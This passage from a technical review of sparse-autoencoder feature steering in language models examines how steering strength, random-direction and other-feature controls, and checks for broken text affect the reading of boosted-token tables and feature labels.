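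Each generated word also changes the context for the next. Once an answer begins with "I am deep in contemplation", a contemplative continuation is likely even without steering. A small difference in the first few predictions can therefore lead to a different voice by the end of the answer. Steering the model at each strength on the same fixed text and comparing the lists of logit changes would separate these effects, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not do this.

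A marker may also rise and fall with steering strength because it is the wrong marker. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a feature labelled as being about encyclopaedic knowledge and the capabilities of AI made disclaimers less common in both directions. They appeared in 38% of 60 unsteered answers, in none at −10 and in 13% at 10. The text at 10 was as varied as the model's normal writing, so breakdown can't explain the fall there. The feature's label does predict it, because an answer that emphasises the model's abilities has less reason to disclaim them. The quoted answer at 10, for example, describes how much information the model can process.

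### A "we" voice in Gemma

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner example in Gemma 2 2B. They labelled a feature as covering AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans, and collected 36 answers to introspective questions at each steering strength. They counted an answer as having a "we" voice if its first three sentences contained at least two words like "we" or "our", and more of these than words like "I" or "my".

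| Strength | Disclaimers | "We" voice |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 0% |
| 200 | 97.2% | 0% |
| 400 | 55.6% | 0% |

At a strength of −200, every answer used the "we" voice. Word variety was 98% of normal and 89% of the answers were lexically intact, so in this case the new behaviour clearly appears in readable text. At −400 and 400, the answers became repetitive.

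At −200, every answer used the "we" voice, and 61% also contained a disclaimer, often written in the plural. The researchers describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but most answers had both.

The response is also steadier than the Qwen feature's. From −200 to 200, where the text stays mostly fluent, raising the strength never reduces disclaimers or increases the "we" voice. A single fixed direction would produce this pattern if adding it promoted disclaimers and subtracting it promoted "we". The label leaves out the second half of what the direction does, but the direction's meaning need not change with strength. The omitted effect appears at negative strengths, and SAE activations are never negative. It might have been predictable from the feature's projected table, if "we" and "our" are among its lowest-scoring tokens.

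### Steady features and broken text

Two more Qwen features show why the text itself needs checking. The first is labelled "humans creating art". As the strength rose from −1000 to 500, the share of answers containing words such as "consciousness" and "meaning" climbed from 0% to 99%, then fell to 92% at 1000. We would expect this pattern from a direction with one stable effect.

For the other feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of answers with philosophical words rose from 3% at −1000 to 51% at 500, then fell to 1% at 1000. It fell because 89% of the answers at 1000 were strings of repeated words or other nonsense, not because the feature's effect reversed.

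An automatic check for repeated words caught this failure but missed others. It flagged none of the disclaimer feature's answers at 500, although their word diversity had fallen by more than half. The check looks for one word repeated at least six times in a row, long runs of a single character, and very short answers, so it doesn't detect a model rearranging the same few phrases.

The average surprise of the text under the unsteered model (log perplexity) is even more misleading here. It was 6.8 times its normal value for the disclaimer feature at 500, but only 1.3 times for another feature whose answers had become single words separated by commas. This is because the unsteered model can predict repetition more easily than a coherent change of voice. Filtering out bad text with this measure would therefore keep the comma-separated words and discard the disclaimer feature's contemplative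 answers.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked introspection features in Qwen to find out whether other features switch to a second coherent behaviour. They generated 12,000 texts at five strengths. Their criterion, fixed in advance, required a feature's usual vocabulary to fall by at least 30 percentage points from its peak, without too much looping or surprise. Eleven features broke down and 38 responded steadily or hardly at all. Only the feature with the comma-separated words met the criterion.

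The screen doesn't show that such switches are rare, because its criterion would also have missed the disclaimer feature, whose usual vocabulary became more common at a strength of 500. The researchers then tried a more general measure, the difference between the nouns in steered and unsteered texts, and had two independent verifiers judge each of the ten most changed cases. The verifiers rejected all ten as broken text. The disclaimer feature at 500 ranked second by this measure, so unless the researchers left it out, the verifiers rejected their main Qwen example too. In Qwen, the strengths that change the model's voice also seem to damage its text. Running the same screen on Gemma or Llama would be more informative, because they stay coherent under the pushes that change their style.

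### What small steps show

At the other end of the scale, Guo and colleagues steered too weakly for a reader to notice. They moved the residual stream along the feature's direction only at the last token of the prompt. The size of the move was a quarter of the standard deviation, across similar prompts, of the residual stream's component in that direction. The median change in the answer's probability was between 0.02% and 0.09% of its original value, depending on the model. An answer with a probability of 34.9% would therefore move to between about 34.91% and 34.93%.

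At this scale, the slope is an almost perfect guide. It had the same sign as the measured effect for all 380 pairs of a feature and a task, and the typical ratio between the two was 1.00. The researchers then increased the push. They did this for the same 380 pairs and for 756 others that a feature-importance method had selected:

| Push in standard deviations | Right sign, 380 pairs | Right sign, 756 pairs |
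|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 753 |
| 5 | 380 | 739 |
| 10 | 379 | 712 |

Even with a push of ten standard deviations, the slope gives the right sign for at least 94% of pairs, but its size is less reliable. With a push as large as the feature's maximum activation, the slope was off by more than half its value for 4% to 24% of the 756 pairs, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of pairs, and the model's top choice for the first token of its answer changed in 30% to 68% of cases. Templeton and colleagues used five times the maximum for several of their demonstrations, so a slope would have predicted the size of those effects poorly.

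These results can be consistent with the Qwen sweep, in which pushing a feature up and pushing it down both reduced disclaimers. Guo and colleagues measured the effect as the difference between a positive and a negative push, divided by the distance between them, so any response that is the same in both directions cancels out. For the Qwen disclaimers, the rates of 34.4% at 500 and 72.9% at −500 would give an average fall of about 19 percentage points per 500 units. That number has a clear sign, but it doesn't show that the negative push also lowered the rate.

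The experiment also followed only one answer per prompt. A boosted-token table is a stricter test because it depends on how thousands of tokens rank against each other. If a small push raises "hill" by 0.2 and "bridge" by 0.1, and a large one raises them by 2 and 3, the slopes have the right sign for both tokens but give the wrong order for the large push. The results are therefore good evidence that a token near the top of a list of slopes will usually still rise under a moderate push, but weaker evidence that it will stay near the top.

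### Choosing the strength after seeing the results

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen write that *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, found a "sweet spot" of steering strengths outside which the model's abilities suffer. The Anthropic team also found effects on behaviour that they had not targeted, and features whose steering effect did not match the contexts that activate them. The Qwen results suggest that checking only for loops would make the useful range look wider than it is.

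Since the range differs between features, researchers often try several strengths and keep the one that scores best, as in AxBench and the experiments of Arad and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did the same in 2026, scoring their features by AxBench's rules.

If we use the same answers to choose the strength and to report its score, the reported score will be too high on average. Suppose a feature has a true score of 0.30 at each of ten strengths, and random variation between answers adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten measured scores will average about 0.45. AxBench avoids this by reporting the score on separate instructions, which would bring the average in this example back to 0.30.

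Even with separate instructions, a bias remains in how we interpret the feature. The judge gives higher scores to answers that include the concept in the feature's label, so the search selects the strength at which the label fits best. A feature that produces the labelled concept at one strength out of ten, and a different readable theme at the other nine, can score as well as one that produces the labelled concept at all ten. The first feature's label is wrong at most strengths, but the benchmark records only the result at the selected one.

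The same bias affects a boosted-token table made at the best-scoring strength. If we chose that strength because it made the model write about bridges, finding "bridge" in the table adds little evidence that the feature is about bridges.

One solution is to fix the strengths before looking at any output. Lee and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with their two target KL divergences, but Lee and colleagues then averaged the results over both, which hides any difference between them. Publishing one list for each strength, and another for the feature's natural activation on texts where it is active, would be more informative. If the lists differ, readers can better judge the feature's role in ordinary text from the list made at its natural activation, and the effects of steering from the list made at the steering strength.

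## Would any push of the same size do the same?

Suppose we fix the strength in advance, compare the model's predictions with and without steering, and find that "bridge" has risen the most. Before we attribute the rise to the feature, we need to know what a push of the same size in a different direction would have done. As we saw, a large push in any direction weakens the prompt's influence on the output and gives the later layers inputs outside the range they were trained on. Some tokens may therefore rise under many directions, and a table of boosted tokens from one direction can't show which ones.

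### Controls for a boosted-token table

The simplest control replaces the feature's direction with a random one but keeps the length of the push and the positions where it is applied. If this boosts a token just as much, the boost comes from the size of the push or from something about the token, such as an unusually long column in the unembedding matrix. One random direction isn't enough, because each has accidental effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

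Uniformly random directions also point mostly into parts of the space where the model's activations hardly vary. A fairer control uses random directions with the same covariance as real activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs whose decoder directions were fixed at random values. These SAEs explained 43% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations with uniform directions and 57% with covariance-matched ones.

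Pushing along other features from the same SAE is a stricter control, because it also detects tokens that rise under decoder directions in general. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Query Lens) show how much the choice of control matters in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They trained three models on synthetic medical notes containing names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then looked for features whose reversal would make the models less likely to reveal this data. In 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data, the log-probability of the private text fell by at least 0.3. Only one combination met all their criteria, which also required the private tokens to fall in rank and both effects to be at least five times those of random directions.

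For names at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen feature had a larger effect than the random directions, but 14 of 20 other features had a larger effect than the chosen one when pushed by the same amount at the same positions. For names at layer 16, the combination that met the criteria, none of the 20 other features had an effect close to the chosen feature's.

Something similar can happen with steering vectors that don't come from an SAE. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that Llama responded selectively to the vector for the intended task, while Qwen responded to several structured directions of the same size.

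*Look Before You Steer* found that pushes of equal strength can differ in effect. If the comparison feature barely affects the prediction at the chosen strength, almost any token on our list will pass the test. We can instead match the two pushes by KL divergence, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for their three-way judge test, but the comparison push may then have to be several times longer, so the two no longer match in size. A token should therefore pass both at equal strength and at equal KL divergence.

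Measuring the listed tokens again on held-out prompts rules out those that rose only because of the texts we happened to use. For example, a token might have a huge gain in one of TokenChange's 32 passages and none in the others.

The earlier check, which counts how often a token appears in other features' tables, needs far more than 20 features. A token that appears in 6% of all tables has a 29% chance (0.94²⁰) of being absent from all 20 tables.

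A meaningless list can pass all of these controls, because a random direction raises its own top ten tokens more than almost any other direction would. To catch this, we need to compare the feature's largest gains with the largest gains under random directions. If the feature's top token gains 5 logits and the top token under a random direction usually gains 2, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

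The controls also need the same tuning as the feature. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared steering vectors for languages with random vectors of the same length on a maths benchmark. The language vectors scored 65.87 and the random ones 62.43. On another benchmark, where the random vectors had length one, the gap was only 0.19 to 1.29 points. The paper's explanation is that a search over layers, strengths and positions can partly adapt even a random direction to the task. Testing a feature at ten strengths and a random direction at only one would therefore give the feature an unfair advantage.

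### The matched-size experiment

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared features with random directions by reading whole answers rather than token lists. In Qwen3-1.7B, they pushed by −500 along each of three features at once, labelled "AI self-disclaimer", "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos", for a total push of about 955. They compared this with separate pushes of −1000 along the "philosophy-of-mind" feature and each of 50 random directions. Three of the six prompts were introspective, and the others asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of car engines and instructions for changing a tyre.

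Under the joint push, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" where a quantity should be. The researchers counted an answer as placeholder text if it had at least two bracketed codes in capitals, like "(CCL)", or one "Vc." followed by a number. As another control, they made five other sets of three features that were active on the practical prompts but unrelated to introspection. Each set's summed direction was about as long as the original's. The loop check in the last column is the earlier automatic check for repeated words.

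| Push | Norm ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | 95% interval | Word diversity (unsteered = 1) | Failed loop check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.8–18.7% | 0.56 | 4.2% |
| One feature, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 0.2–6.0% | 0.65 | 4.4% |
| Random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.1–0.5% | 0.65 | 8.5% |
| Five other sets of three, −500 | – | – | 0 of 360 | 0–1.1% | 0.30–1.17 | 8.3–54.2% |

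So neither the size of the push nor the number of features can explain the placeholder text. The original three features differed in the kind of damage they did, but they did not do more damage overall. Random directions and the mildest of the other sets both failed the loop check twice as often as the original three.

The evidence for even this is only seven answers, four of them recipes and two about tyres. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts are 4 of 12 for the joint push and 2 of 400 for random directions, so the difference doesn't come from the mix of prompts. The comparison with the single feature is weaker because the two intervals overlap. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the test assumes independent answers, and up to 15 of these came from the same prompt.

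The way the researchers counted placeholder text may also favour the joint push. The "Vc." pattern matches a quirk of one of the joint answers, so they probably wrote the rule after seeing that answer. Another set of features might produce filler that the rule misses. But three of the six random answers that the rule caught contained ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)", so the true rate for random directions is probably even lower.

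### The same comparison in Gemma and Llama

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers pushed by +200 along each of three nearly perpendicular features, for a total push of about 345. On the practical prompts, 21 of 36 answers (58%) failed the loop check, compared with 2 of 120 (1.7%) for pushes of the same size in random directions. One recipe was titled "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". With the sign reversed, the failure rates were 2.8% for the features and 5.0% for random directions, so the effect appears only when the push is positive.

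This replicates the Qwen result only loosely, because the outcome is now the loop check, which random directions failed more often in Qwen. It also doesn't show that three features do more than one, because the researchers did not test a single Gemma feature at 345. The single feature caused no failures on these prompts at 200 and a 39% failure rate at 400.

In Llama 3.1 8B they did match all three kinds of push for size. These are the results for negative pushes on the practical prompts:

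| Push | Failed loop check | Word diversity (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Three features | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions | 0% | 0.90 |

Here, feature directions clearly do more damage than random ones, but pushing three features does not clearly do more damage than pushing one equally hard. Comparing a boosted-token table with random directions is therefore too weak a test in Llama. A feature push could boost a token more than random pushes do, and the boost could still reflect the disruption that strong feature pushes cause in general.

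### Why random directions are not harmless

In Qwen, random pushes cut word diversity by a third, and only 13% of the answers met the researchers' standard for intact text. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any one feature, but it has a small component along all of them. Qwen3-1.7B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so a random push of size 1000 typically moves the activation by about 1000/√2048 ≈ 22 along each decoder direction. That is not small compared with the differences in average activation that the researchers used to find their features, none of which exceeded about 32.

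Steering in a random direction shows how another push of the same size changes the model's output. We still need the unsteered model as the baseline, because a random push also disturbs the model. If a token's probability rises above that baseline under both the feature push and the random push, the feature push still raised it.

### How to check that the text is intact

These comparisons depend on recognising broken text, and the usual automatic checks miss much of it. When the researchers pushed Qwen by +500 along the three features, none of the 36 practical answers was intact, and word diversity fell to 35% of normal. But no answer failed the loop check, and 32 contained words such as "consciousness" or "reality", so the steering looks very effective if judged by those two measures alone.

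The measures can give conflicting results for the same text. For example, "I ponder on the nature of thought. I ponder on the nature of mind." has 14 words, 8 of them different, so its type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) is 0.57. If unsteered answers to the same prompts average 0.80, its diversity ratio is 0.57/0.80 ≈ 0.71. The text fails both parts of the rule for intact text, because its type-token ratio is below 0.60 and "I ponder on the nature" appears twice. But it passes the loop check, because no word occurs several times in a row.

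Diversity alone isn't enough either. In one of the five other sets of features, 54% of answers failed the loop check, yet the diversity ratio was 1.17. Very short answers could produce this combination, since they fail the loop check but have few chances to repeat a word. For the same reason, longer texts tend to have lower type-token ratios, so we should compare texts of similar length. The researchers chose the 0.60 threshold by inspection and did not calibrate it against human ratings. Recipes and instructions also repeat phrases when nothing is wrong, so they are more likely to fail the intact rule.

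A next-token table contains no generated text to check, but we can have the model write a few answers at the same steering strength. If the answers are broken, the table describes the model at a strength nobody would use.

### When other features stand in

Pushing by −500 along any one of the three Qwen features left the practical answers readable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that each feature can substitute for the others, so that only suppressing all three removes what they provide together.

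If features often substitute for each other, single-feature experiments will understate what each one does. Suppose three features each send 4 units to a later neuron whose output can't exceed 4. With all three active, the input is 12 and the output is 4. Removing one feature lowers the input to 8 but leaves the output at 4, while removing all three brings the output to zero. A Zero-Out table for any of the features would omit the tokens that this neuron promotes, even though each feature alone is enough to promote them.

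Liu and colleagues found signs of such interchangeability in Gemma 2 2B. They took a steering set of the 100 highest-ranked features and replaced half of them with random picks from those ranked between 50th and 150th. Across 32 repetitions, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original. This may be because a concept can be split across several features. Such splitting also complicates the other-feature control, because a genuine token will fail the control if the comparison feature is another part of the same concept. It is therefore sensible to exclude comparison features whose decoder directions are close to that of the feature under test.

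The recipe results are weaker evidence for substitution. The researchers chose these features because they were more active on introspective answers than on practical ones. The features were probably barely active in recipes, so the push had little to suppress and mostly added the reverse of each feature.

The total size of the push also differs between steering with one feature at −500 and steering with three. Pushing by −500 along any two of the features left most recipes and tyre instructions readable but broke the engine explanation. Each feature alone also broke the engine explanation at −1000, which suggests that the total size of the push matters a good deal. Clamping the features to zero, singly and together, on texts where they are active would be a better test of whether they can substitute for one another.

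### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues extended the random-direction control to the whole dictionary. They trained some SAEs with frozen random decoder directions and others whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The frozen version used covariance-matched directions.

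| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random start | Frozen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% | 57% |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The causal editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. Top-context labels predicted activations almost as well for the SAE kept near its random start (0.88 accuracy) as for the trained one (0.90).

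The paper says that its random baselines match trained SAEs, but this is partly because it quotes the best baseline for each measure. "Near random" also overstates how random the vectors are. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training therefore had plenty of room to find useful directions. The frozen SAEs had no such room and did much worse at causal editing.

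The study did not compare token lists. But if a feature's decoder direction is random and frozen, its token list must be noise, however well its label predicts its activations. So a label that predicts activations well is not evidence that the feature's token list means anything.

### Applying the controls to one table

In a hypothetical example, the measured table for a feature labelled "bridges" has seven tokens. The first column gives each token's average logit gain. The next three give its largest gain under each of three controls: 20 random directions of equal length, 20 other features at equal strength, and the same 20 features at equal KL divergence. A token fails if any control raises its logit by more than half as much as the "bridges" feature does. It also fails if its gain on new passages is less than half of the original, or if it appears in the tables of more than 10 of 1,000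 other features. A cross marks each failure.

| Token | Gain | Random directions | Other features, equal strength | Other features, equal KL | New passages | In other tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bridge" | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 0.2% |
| reserved placeholder | 4.4 | 4.1 ✗ | 3.9 ✗ | 4.2 ✗ | 4.4 | 31% ✗ |
| "very" | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 ✗ | 3.0 ✗ | 3.7 | 8% ✗ |
| "river" | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.4 ✗ | 3.5 | 0.6% |
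| "Thames" | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 ✗ | 0.1% |
| "Href" | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 6% ✗ |
| "span" | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.3% |

The placeholder rises under almost any push. "Very" passes the random control but rises under other decoder directions, so checking the table only against random directions would not have removed it. "Thames" came from a few passages about London in the original sample. "Href" passes both comparisons with the 20 features because none of them promoted it, and it can be caught only by using the larger collection of tables.

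"Bridge" and "span" pass all the checks, but we should still compare them with the tokens that gain most under the random directions, whichever tokens those are. If no token other than the placeholder gains more than 2.1 under any random direction, both stand out from chance, "bridge" by a wide margin and "span" by a small one.

"River" fails this test because a feature about lakes promotes it almost as much as the bridge feature does, once the lake feature is pushed hard enough to match the bridge feature's KL divergence. At equal strength, the lake feature has little effect. The token is therefore weak evidence for naming the bridge feature, since a related feature shares it. But the bridge feature consistently promotes "river" on new passages, so someone steering with it should expect rivers to turn up in the text.
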